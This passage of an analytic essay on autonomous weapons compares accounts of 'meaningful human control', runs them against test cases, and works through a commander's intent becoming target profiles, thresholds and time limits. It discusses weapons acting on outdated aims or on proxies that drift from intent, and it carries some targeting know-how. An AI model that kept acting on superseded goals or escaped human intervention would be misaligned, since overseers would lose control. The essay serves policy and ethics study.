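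### The freedom to hold fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that a weapon could follow the law better than any soldier, and still object to it. They start from the point, which they call uncontested, that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. For example, an enemy soldier taking a bath behind the lines is a lawful target, but a soldier who spares him breaks no rule of war.

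Their main example comes from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot, partly because the trousers made the man so plainly a fellow creature.

Other writers have used such stories to argue for compassion. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, feared that weapons set to use all the force the law allows would take lives that soldiers might have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky share the worry but base their argument on choice itself. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, or on a whim he can't explain, and the outcome is open until he acts. Their argument therefore doesn't require proof that soldiers are kind on the whole, which would be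 difficult to provide.

One of their two conclusions is about dignity. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life, and argue that people need to believe their fate isn't fixed in advance. The soldier keeps his humanity because he can refuse, and the person he is aiming at can still hope. An autonomous weapon takes away both the soldier's ability to refuse and the target's hope.

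The other conclusion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which treats violence as a compromise with a bad situation. Because the law does not require attacks, a war need not grow as large as the law allows. They fear that autonomous weapons could use all permissible force "all the time, against all legitimate targets".

They accept that autonomous weapons could reduce suffering so dramatically that this outweighs the loss of choice, though they don't say how large the reduction would have to be. They would put the burden on governments to make that case, ideally in the legal review of each new weapon. They find no explicit rule in IHL that requires human control, and they look to human rights law for firmer support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which then included Shany, stated that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about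 the right to life. They acknowledge that states may not accept this reading.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument from the structure of the law would be weaker if engineers could program restraint, but they reply that programmed mercy would still follow preset rules and that they see few signs that states plan to build it. They should concede more, because commanders can already restrain these weapons without new technology. A commander who tells a weapon to attack only radars, only in one valley and only until noon has refrained from most of the attacks the law would permit. Whether these weapons use force to the legal limit therefore depends on how people set them. However, people can't program exceptions that nobody foresaw.

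Human discretion also leaves room for cruelty. Heller points to a monitoring project that listed 20 conflicts in which more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. A weapon that never attacked anyone it had identified as a civilian would not carry out some orders that many soldiers obey. Mercy is also fairly rare, since about 90 percent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. It has risks too. Walzer also tells of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who came upon a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

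Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that they never claimed soldiers were merciful. But if choice is valuable whatever people do with it, that value must be weighed against actual deaths, and they don't say how. Their standard for choice is also very low. They argue that decision-support systems leave human agency intact even when operators defer to them heavily, because the operators could still formally refuse. By that standard, an operator who approved every recommendation within seconds would have kept his agency, and his victims would have kept their hope of mercy. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot is also free not to press the switch, but unlike Orwell, who saw the soldier he chose not to shoot, he could not see the people below through the cloud.

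### Dignity and respect

A more common version of the dignity argument is that a machine has no idea what a human life is, so letting it kill someone treats that person as an object. Heller replies that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet hardly knows its victims as individuals either. The people below can't tell whether a human or a computer released the bomb. He also cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's suggestion that it might be worse to be killed by someone who could take pity on you but won't.

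Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, offers a more careful version based on respect. He begins with Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever we deliberately do to other people must acknowledge them as persons. If a robot kills someone, that relationship seems missing, because nobody has decided that this person should die. But Sparrow recognizes that we could equally regard the robot as a tool an officer uses to kill. The officer doesn't know who the victims will be, but neither does someone who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

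Sparrow therefore turns to the means of killing. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines what expresses contempt, and Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone does. He concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, but admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

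Sparrow's argument may be weaker than he thinks. People can be repelled by a weapon because it is unfamiliar, and the feeling may fade once armies use it widely. His argument would then lose most of its force, even though the weapon hadn't changed. He also grants, in a passage that Heller quotes, that there would be a strong case for autonomous weapons if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do. Heller thinks that no argument can settle whether death by machine is specially degrading, and that people either accept the idea or reject it. That view is a little hasty, since Sparrow does give reasons. Still, better accuracy won't settle the question, which hardly arises for a gun that shoots down missiles.

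### Every strike, or only the purpose?

Heyns wanted the most human involvement, writing that a human being "should decide afresh" on each use of force. Few of the arguments above require that much. A general order can supply a purpose, and the people who certify a weapon before launch can answer for it. Even Shany and Shereshevsky, who insist on a human role during the attack itself, would accept a supervisor who can intervene. A crew that watches its ship's Phalanx and can switch it off would satisfy them without having to approve any shots.

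However, people need to do more than set a weapon's purpose, because judgements about civilian harm depend on facts that change. A commander can decide at dawn that destroying a radar would justify two civilian deaths, but she can't know then how many civilians will be next to it at noon. Either someone has to keep watch and be able to call off the attack, or the weapon has to stay where the facts can't change much, such as in deep water where only warships are present.

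That sort of confinement is close to impossible for a weapon that attacks people in a town, because people surrender, fall wounded, and pick up weapons and put them down again. The case for a person close to each attack is strongest here, but so is Heller's warning that a frightened person under time pressure will get it wrong. Settling this disagreement requires evidence about how often people and machines make mistakes in the same conditions, and whether a supervisor has enough time and information to catch those mistakes.

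Better weapons may make it easier to decide to go to war, an objection that Anderson also considered for drones. Heller finds it the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, though he thinks it applies to most modern arms. Governments that send machines lose fewer soldiers. If the machines are also more precise, fewer foreign civilians die, which matters to voters too. In experiments with two Western publics, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action fell as the expected or actual number of civilian deaths rose. Heller still doesn't think the objection justifies a ban, which would expose soldiers, including those defending their own country against invasion, to avoidable danger in order to restrain politicians. But if he is right about the effect, public dislike of casualties will restrain governments less as these weapons improve, and more will depend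 on the judgement of whoever decides to fight.

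## When human direction counts as meaningful

If people must direct a weapon without approving every shot, someone has to decide how much direction is enough. Since 2013, most debate about this has used the phrase "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, coined it when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control "over individual attacks" but said little about what it would involve. Heather Roff, who later worked with him on the idea, writes in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that Moyes privately called it a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Scholars have since tried to turn it into a standard that a weapon can meet or fail.

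Their proposals are easier to compare on particular cases. Here are four:

1. Missiles are approaching a warship, and the crew switches on a gun like the Phalanx and supervises it.
2. An officer launches a munition that circles over an area for hours until it detects an air-defence radar, then dives into it. Nobody can contact the munition after launch. (Israel's Harpy NG can search for up to nine hours.)
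3. Software produces a list of buildings to attack. An officer approves each one in a few seconds without looking at the evidence.
4. A weapon never misidentifies a target and never breaks a limit. It is destroying radars to prepare for an air campaign. The commanders have dropped the campaign because the enemy has offered to talk, but nobody has changed the weapon's orders.

Assume that the strikes in the last case are still lawful, because the two sides haven't agreed a ceasefire.

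### What the accounts require

Moyes and Heather Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, named four elements of human control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, how the technology works and where it will operate;
- timely action by a person, and the potential for timely intervention;
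- accountability to a certain standard.

People must exercise this control over each attack, because the law requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. A weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and a general's order for the whole campaign isn't enough. Moyes and Roff leave open how large an attack can be, since one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. They don't require a person to pull the trigger, and where a weapon works faster than people can, they would let another system intervene.

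In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven derived two conditions for such control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control what they do if the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so signing a form does not by itself meet the condition.

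Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini begin by identifying three roles for the person directing the weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an "accountability attractor", the person is someone a court could convict if the weapon did what would be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a human being makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

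How much control these roles require depends, for Amoroso and Tamburrini, on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They use a ladder with five levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them |
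| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it |
| 5 | The weapon works alone, from goals that people set before or at launch |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the area and time frame are narrow enough to reliably trace each targeting decision to a person.

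Nathan Wood (2026) thinks such standards are often too strict. He argues that people can control a weapon that nobody is supervising if it extends the user's will. The user decides on a result, knows the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and narrows the possibilities further by choosing the place, time and target settings. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell tanks from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites, or sends it out at night when farmers and builders are at home. Wood contrasts this with a system to which people offload their will by deferring to its output instead of judging for themselves. He assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

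Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would give up the word "control". Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and his co-authors would treat machines in a similar way. The machine acts by itself within the commander's intent, and the commander remains accountable. For this they require a machine with enough autonomy to interpret an intent and plan around it, responsible design, and communication in both directions. They argue that close supervision throws away the machine's speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. (Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for something else, a set of instructions written in advance, like those that patients leave about their medical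 care.)

### The ship's gun and the radar munition

Almost nobody objects to the ship's gun, so an account that condemned it would be hard to defend. Wood argues that Article 36's call for control over "individual attacks" does condemn it, as a disguised ban on missile defences and everything else that works without a person approving each engagement. The 2013 slogan is easily read that way. But the 2016 paper lets one attack include several uses of force, so a crew that switches on the gun against one salvo, and can switch it off, has arguably ordered a single attack. That argument would fail if the gun stayed on for a month.

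The gun also does fairly well on tracking. The crew wants to stop the missiles, and on the open sea the main other consideration is whether the approaching object might be a friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat missile defence as a good candidate for an exception at level 4, because it is purely defensive and attacks only objects.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues say that a robot with a limited set of actions can't interpret a commander's intent. A gun that shoots at fast objects is such a robot, so it is under human control but not under command in their sense. This odd result doesn't make the gun worrying, but it casts doubt on whether command can replace control. If it did, the simplest autonomous weapons, including land mines, would have no standard to meet.

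The accounts differ more sharply on the radar munition. The officer's information about the area may still be accurate an hour after launch, but by the sixth hour the enemy may have moved the radar next to a school. The munition destroys itself when it strikes, so it can't break the rule against moving from one attack to the next. It still fails Moyes and Roff's test, because the officer's information is out of date and nobody can intervene.

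Under Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's account, the munition easily meets the tracing condition, because the officer who launched it knew what it does. The tracking condition is the problem, because the munition detects the radar but not the school. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the munition at level 5 and reject it. They regard its ability to circle for hours as a reason to demand more human control.

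Wood disagrees, at least about the word "control". He says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, though not where the bullets land, and is using it in a criminally negligent way. Likewise, an officer who understands the munition and sends it over a town for nine hours controls it and is misusing it. But Wood adds that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time.

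So all of them would probably condemn the same nine-hour flight over a town, and part of the dispute is about wording. Wood's wording prevents the officer from pleading that the weapon was out of control, but it also means that people living beneath the weapon would learn very little about their safety from hearing that it is "under meaningful human control."

Hepworth and colleagues would fail this munition because it can neither interpret an intent nor report back. They don't object to lost contact in itself, and contact is lost in the story they use to explain their idea. A driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if any change would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle can't get its message through,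 so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

This behaviour is admirable in an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon. A munition that had lost contact and found no radars in its assigned area might search slightly beyond the boundary. This would serve the commander's intent, but the commander may have drawn the boundary there because of a hospital on the other side. The paper presents its framework as suitable for autonomous weapons too, but its only worked example is the ambulance. Anyone applying the framework to weapons would have to separate the limits a machine may relax from those it may never relax.

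### A list approved in seconds

Of the four cases, only the target list has a person approving every strike, but its human direction is the least meaningful. All five accounts require more than the formal power to refuse, which Shany and Shereshevsky considered enough.

The approvals don't meet Moyes and Roff's standard, because the officer is pressing a button without awareness. They also fail the tracing condition, because the officer named on the record has no moral understanding of these strikes. The software's designers may understand the program very well and still know nothing about the buildings. The officer ranks fairly high on Amoroso and Tamburrini's ladder, at level 2 or 3, so the arrangement would be acceptable if the ladder were the only test. But an officer who hasn't looked can't act as a fail-safe, so the arrangement fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require training,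 and systems that give operators reasons they can understand.

Wood worries more about this software than about many weapons that fire by themselves. The software gives its answer first, and all of the officer's later thinking starts from that answer. People who come to trust the software more than themselves stop acting as moral agents and become, in his phrase, "meat-robots pressing buttons". He accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

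Wood's contrast is too sharp, though. He says that people who use autonomous weapons must think through the whole engagement before launch. Responsible users do, but a lazy one could accept whatever area and settings a planning program suggested, and would offload just as much thinking. The amount people offload depends on how they use a system, as Wood partly concedes when he says that not all decision-support software has this effect.

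Hepworth and colleagues would probably reject the list as well. In their story, the commander weighs the three routes before choosing one, and shared understanding is one of their principles. But they set no minimum for how much attention an approval needs, so an armed force in a hurry could claim to follow their principles.

The real fault in the test case is that nobody examined the buildings at any stage, not that the approval took only a few seconds. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot also acts quickly, but on a target that other people had examined beforehand. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among the designers who choose the training data, the commanders who set the conditions of use, and the operators who guide, watch and stop the system. It concludes that operators have, in some ways, the least control. If analysts had spent weeks on the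 target list, a quick approval at the end would do little harm.

### A faultless weapon with an outdated aim

Moyes and Roff answer the last case most clearly. They write that if the user's goal changes, human control requires people to align the system with the new goal and to have some assurance that it is aligned. Nobody has done so in this case, so the weapon does not meet their requirement.

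The weapon fails on tracking too, since it responds to reasons its commanders no longer hold. It fully satisfies tracing, because an investigator could find the general who gave the order, and the general would have to answer for strikes that no one on either side wanted. Being able to identify a responsible person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's account doesn't clearly settle whether human direction is meaningful in this case. Suppose an operator who is well informed about the radars, but not about the talks, approves each strike. The strikes are lawful, so there is no violation for a fail-safe to prevent. The operator could stand trial if something went wrong, and a human is making the decisions. All three roles are therefore filled, even though the strikes are wrecking the negotiations. One could stretch the role of moral agent to cover the case,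 since killing is supposed to express a human intention, but it isn't obvious whether the operator's intention counts or the government's.

Wood would say that the weapon is under control. In a similar example, he sets his office thermostat to a comfortable temperature, forgetting that a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit. He says the thermostat is still under his control even if he can change the setting only early in the morning, and that the fault is his own. By the same reasoning, the commanders control the weapon and have neglected to change its orders.

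That is fair as far as blame goes, provided the commanders can reach the weapon. But the man with the thermostat only overlooks a reason to change the temperature, whereas the commanders have changed their minds and the weapon is still carrying out an intention they no longer have. This is unavoidable with a shell that spends half a minute in the air. But when a weapon works for weeks and people have no way of stopping it, it is hard to see how they are directing it. A time limit of the kind Wood recommends would reduce the problem, as it would for the CAPTOR mine after an armistice.

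The weapon fails on the command account because it no longer acts within its commander's intent, but a machine that has lost contact can't detect this. A human subordinate might hear about the talks on the news and hesitate, whereas a machine built to overcome obstacles would keep acting on the last intent it received, and a more capable machine would do more damage.

### Comparing the verdicts

The table gives the verdict each account supports. Most entries apply an account's conditions to a case its authors don't specifically discuss.

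| Case | Moyes and Roff | Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Wood | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Passes, if one salvo counts as one attack | Probably passes | Passes, if states agree on an exception | Passes | Too simple to command |
| Radar munition | Fails | Fails on tracking | Fails | Passes, if the user understands and limits it | Fails |
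| List approved in seconds | Fails | Fails | Fails, despite its place on the ladder | Fails | Probably fails |
| Outdated aim | Fails | Fails on tracking | Unclear | Passes, and the commanders are at fault | Fails |

Most of the disagreement is about timing. Wood judges control by what the user knew and decided at launch, so later events can't undo it. Moyes and Roff, and the two philosophers who proposed the tracking and tracing conditions, expect the weapon's behavior to keep reflecting people's reasons until it strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini also care about what happens after launch, but they mainly aim to prevent unlawful killing, so their account can allow a strike that is lawful but pointless.

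Better identification would change few of these verdicts. It could keep the ship's gun from firing on a friendly aircraft, but it would not help with the radar munition or the weapon with the outdated aim. The verdict on the target list is debatable, because some philosophers think people should defer to software that is reliable enough. If the list were nearly always right, an officer who second-guessed it might well get more people killed. Even then, somebody would have to decide whether buildings of that kind were worth attacking.

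None of the accounts handles all four cases well. The most sensible standard would probably combine Wood's demand that users understand a weapon and confine it tightly with Moyes and Roff's rule that the weapon must follow when the goal changes. Of the four cases, only the ship's gun would pass, although a radar munition could also pass if it flew for 20 minutes over open desert. This standard would still need a definition of "tightly", and the accounts can't supply one for every weapon.

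### The dispute over the phrase

Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, pointed out that governments could all endorse the phrase and mean different things by it. One might require a person to approve each action, another might require only that a person be able to veto it, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control.

She thinks the vagueness may be an advantage, because states agree more readily on a broad principle and can argue about its content later. The law of war already contains such rules, including the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Her example is discouraging, however, because that ban didn't settle whether anti-personnel mines were lawful. Campaigners said it already outlawed them, but the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently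 unlawful. The states that wanted to get rid of the mines negotiated a treaty that bans them by name.

Crootof worries more about a definition that is clear but too strict. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Critics answered that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since the invention of the catapult. The conditions would also forbid the ship's gun, because its crew has no time to deliberate. Crootof therefore wants the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to set the minimum, and would reject any definition that puts human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

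The floor is a good defence against bad definitions, but it doesn't specify what a good definition would add. Something is missing, because the weapon with the outdated aim can comply with all three rules and still ruin a peace. Crootof also doubts that meaningful control would close the accountability gap. A well-informed commander may use a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody foresaw, and international criminal law convicts only people who acted wilfully. She proposes making states pay for such harm under a law of "war torts". If she is right, the person to whom an outcome is traced will often have understood the weapon and committed no crime.

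Arthur Holland Michel (2026) argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that "meaningful" is too vague for any practical use, even after more than a dozen years of talks. He also finds the term passive, because diplomats use it to describe having certain control mechanisms in place, which may include a kill switch that nobody ever touches. He proposes "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive, knows their own biases and notices when they are too tired to judge. The weapon's interface could help, for instance by blocking an approval until the user has checked another source for civilians nearby.

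He describes the trouble with the target list very well, but existing accounts come closest to agreeing on that case, so the phrase can't be useless. Moyes and Roff ruled out thoughtless approvals ten years before he wrote. His replacement term also has difficulties. He says that nobody can rush a mindful act, but a crew with missiles coming in has to rush. They could be mindful when they decide to switch the gun on, though hardly about each shot. An attentive operator who hadn't been told about the talks would also keep bombing radars. He admits that it may be too late to change the word, and suggests that investigators could at least ask whether the user paid attention and questioned the machine, which would be worth doing under either term.

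In her essay for CERL, Roff defends the phrase by arguing that people have misread it. She says it meant the rules and processes that people set up before, during and after a war, not physical control, which archers give up when they release the string. She also argues that the American term "appropriate human judgment" means much the same thing. Yet she complains that participants keep changing the criteria, and concedes that she has seen little clarity come from ten years of debate. The UN's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more exact.

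Moyes meant the phrase to start negotiations, so it didn't need to be exact, but a commander launching a weapon needs more precise guidance. A more practical suggestion, made in Just Security, is that states specify who exercises judgement, when and where. For the radar munition, an officer would decide how many minutes the intelligence will stay reliable and set the weapon to stop searching after that. For the weapon with the outdated aim, a named person would be responsible for telling the operators when the commanders have changed their minds.

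## How a commander's purpose becomes instructions for a weapon

An autonomous weapon works from sensor patterns, map coordinates and times. Staff and engineers have to translate a commander's purpose into these terms, and each step leaves out part of that purpose.

Suppose a commander gives the order "stop rocket fire from this valley without driving out its inhabitants". In this invented example, about 3,000 people farm the valley. Enemy troops hide nine truck-mounted rocket launchers in the orchards and fire at a town 15 kilometres away. The commander has munitions that can circle overhead, find launchers and attack them without further approval.

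### From the order to the strike

The staff know that the commander gave the order because the town is suffering and the farmers have so far refused to help the enemy. A munition can't use this information, so the staff choose things they can count, which are rockets fired and launchers destroyed. These cover the first half of the order fairly well. The staff have no measure for the second half, which is to keep people from leaving, and they assume that people will stay if the strikes don't hurt anyone. This assumption leaves out the commander's reason for wanting them to stay.

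The rules of engagement, a force's orders about when it may use its weapons, come next. In this case they forbid strikes within 200 metres of an inhabited house. A munition can check its position against a map of buildings, so the instructions use mapped houses as a proxy for inhabited ones. The map doesn't show that a family is sleeping in a packing shed because their roof fell in. The 200-metre limit protects people only from the blast, and an explosion 250 metres away at three in the morning may still frighten them into leaving.

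The engineers then need a target profile. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares two kinds, both modelled on Israeli weapons. The first is that of the Harpy, which searches for the signals of hostile air-defence radars. Those signals define its category of target. The second is that of a bomb like the SPICE-250, which Sari imagines searching an area by itself. The bomb compares camera images with features that software has learned to associate with a type of vehicle. Those features are only a proxy for what makes the vehicle a lawful target, so a match is no more reliable than the connection between the two.

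Firing reveals a launcher, but by then its rockets are heading for the town. The engineers therefore base the target profile on learned features, chiefly a long truck with a bank of tubes on the back. A farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipe can look much the same. An abandoned launcher can also match, because the profile describes what a launcher looks like and doesn't include whether anyone is using it.

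The mission parameters are easier to express. The munitions may search 12 square kilometres from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. and make up to nine attacks, only on launchers. The staff chose those hours because the fields should be empty, using the time as a proxy for the absence of farmers. That proxy is unreliable in a dry summer, when farmers irrigate at night.

Someone also has to set the classifier's threshold, the score at which a vehicle counts as a launcher. Suppose the score is a trustworthy probability p, destroying a launcher is worth B, and destroying a farm truck costs C. An attack does more good than harm on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

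p > C / (B + C)

If hitting a farm truck is 9 times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, the threshold for attacking should be a 0.9 probability that the target is a launcher. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99. This apparently technical setting therefore depends on a judgement about how much a farmer and his truck matter. It also treats every truck alike, whereas the commander would mind the third mistake far more than the first if the third emptied a village.

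The law sets no numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial". Read literally, the Norwegian standard is a threshold just above 0.5. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed standard, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. The formula also implies that the threshold should vary, since B and C change from one situation to the next, but the munition keeps its original setting until someone changes it.

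At 2 a.m. a munition detects a vehicle that scores 0.96 and dives at it. It can transmit the time, the place and a last image, and the staff count this as a success. But the image can't show whether the rocket fire will stop or who will leave in the morning.

### When every strike succeeds

Suppose the munitions destroy all nine launchers in five nights, hit nothing else and kill no civilians. But residents can hear the munitions circling every night, and the rockets on the burning trucks go off among the trees. Farmers stop irrigating, and by the end of the week 2,000 of the 3,000 inhabitants have left. Enemy troops move into the empty houses, which hide them better than the orchards did, and bring up new launchers. A month later the town is under fire again, and both halves of the order have failed even though the weapon destroyed every launcher it was set to find.

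Nobody disobeyed, and each translation was reasonable when the staff made it. But they had a measure for launchers and not for departures, so nothing in the instructions could stop the attacks when families began to leave. The commander wanted more than the law requires, so the proportionality rule wouldn't have stopped the attacks either. It covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property, but not people leaving out of fear.

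Nine strikes by piloted aircraft might have emptied the valley too, so the fault was in the plan rather than the weapon. But a crew that could see the road could have reported loaded cars on the second night, when the commander still had time to reconsider. If munitions report only on launchers, somebody else has to watch the road.

### Why proportionality is hard to encode

A weapon that could judge proportionality for itself would need to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the harm is easier to estimate. The ICRC includes indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if the attacker can reasonably foresee it, such as crops failing after a burning launcher destroys an irrigation pump. Software with a good enough map could estimate some of this harm.

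Military advantage is harder because it depends on circumstances beyond the launcher itself. The ICRC points out that destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the wider military situation changes. A launcher may threaten a crowded town on Monday, but by Thursday the townspeople may have moved out of range or the enemy may have run out of rockets. The launcher would look the same on both days. Its importance depends on a plan that officers at headquarters keep revising. Engineers could give the munition a number for the launcher's value, but a number set on Monday could be out of date by Thursday.

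States also disagree about how much of an attack to count when judging its military advantage. Ten of them, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that the advantage should be judged for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several against the radars of one air-defence system, provided the whole attack has defined limits. If the town will be safe only when all nine launchers are destroyed, the first eight strikes achieve little when judged individually and could justify very little civilian harm, while the ninth could justify a great deal. Under the whole-attack method, all nine strikes share the advantage. A programmer would have to choose between these methods, and under the second would also need to know whether the unit can destroy all nine launchers, because if it runs out of munitions after six, it won't gain the advantage that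 justified those strikes.

Timing is also a difficulty. Sari argues that the rule applies only once there is a specific target, but an autonomous weapon finds its target after launch. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who judge each attack, which is slow. The software can make the judgement, but nearly everyone agrees that present AI is not sophisticated enough. Or engineers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. That might work in a desert, but the valley's orchards, walls and irrigation ditches are all civilian property, so a munition that strictly followed that instruction would hardly ever attack there.

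Sari rejects the ICRC's view that users can judge every possible strike before activation, because nobody can verify a particular truck before the weapon finds it. In his view, anyone who reserves all legal judgement for people must either call every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not do, or accept that machines make some of those judgements. The ICRC could answer that if only launchers can enter an area, the user has already verified whatever the weapon will find there. That is a good answer for a fenced military base, but it is weak for a valley where trucks come and go.

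### What narrows the gap and what widens it

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) called for a close connection between what the user intends and what happens in a specific attack. Limits on area and time help because they leave less room for the situation to change. Suppose that something which would alter the commander's judgement, such as a family moving into a shed, happens about once an hour in every 100 square kilometres. If these events are independent and come at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a mission is:

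1 − exp(−0.01 × area × time)

The risk is 62 percent over the full 12 square kilometres and 8 hours, but 2 percent over 2 square kilometres and one hour. These figures are not forecasts, because real events come in clusters when families flee together, but they show how quickly the risk falls when a commander reduces both area and time.

A limit on target type reduces the number of changes that matter, because a rocket launcher will still be a weapon the next morning. A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage and creates a pause, though it doesn't make any change less likely. If the commander allows two attacks at a time, the staff can find out whether people are leaving before releasing more munitions. That check covers the half of the order that the instructions left out. But the pause also gives the enemy time to move the remaining launchers, and more rockets hit the town.

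When people can't intervene after launch, the ICRC would require a weapon to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC also wants a backup that switches the weapon off once it no longer serves the military purpose it was launched for. No sensor can detect that moment, so the backup would probably be a timer, and someone would have to guess beforehand how long the purpose will last.

Learning during use widens the gap between the commander's purpose and what the weapon looks for. Suppose the classifier adjusts itself after each attack. It finds two launchers under green tarpaulins and gives tarpaulins more weight, although farmers also cover their hay with them. The order hasn't changed, but the weapon is now partly looking for tarpaulins. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful, if its functioning can change in this way after activation. It also wants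 a new legal review whenever learning affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. If the learning happens between missions, engineers can test the new version and the commander can refuse to use it.

A changed situation can have the same effect without any learning. The ICRC warns that a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In the valley, each strike would leave fewer launchers to find and put more loaded farm trucks on the road, so farm trucks would make up a growing share of the vehicles that match the profile.

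### Directives written in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders work through such problems beforehand and record the results in an "advance control directive". She models this on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. She has in mind machines that act too fast for people to follow, machines that do little for so long that people stop paying attention, and swarms with too many members to watch.

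Before deployment, the commander rehearses the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down events that would be too fast to follow and speed up those that would be tedious. From these rehearsals they work out which actions the machine may take and what should trigger them. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive, including:

- the machine's abilities and the conditions in which it works;
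- the missions and parameters the commander authorises;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- the records the machine must keep for a later review.

She argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out why. She leaves the details to each country and doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

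During a rehearsal for the valley, someone might ask what the munitions should do if families start to leave. The directive could then include a rule that the munitions must stop if more than 20 loaded vehicles drive out in one night. Market day traffic might trigger this rule by mistake, but the instructions would at least address the second half of the order.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but there is a wealth of evidence that they have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and no conversation covers every possibility. She argues that a machine, by contrast, can be restricted to a few functions and won't depart from the actions people have authorised.

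Restricting the functions helps. But when a patient's directive doesn't fit the circumstances, a relative or doctor can still ask what the patient would have wanted. A munition can follow the trigger conditions, but it can make little use of the page about the commander's values, which will mainly help investigators afterwards. The patient is also deciding about her own body, while the people of the valley haven't consented to the commander's directive. Devitt points out that commanders run risks too, including legal responsibility and lasting moral distress, but these are very different from the risks the villagers face.

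Article 36 objects to this way of deciding in a 2019 note on weapons that target people. The group considers it unacceptable for attackers to give up their freedom to hold fire by binding themselves in advance to an algorithm. Taken strictly, the objection would apply to any weapon that can't be recalled, even a shell in flight. It becomes much stronger as the time between the decision and the strike grows from seconds to days.

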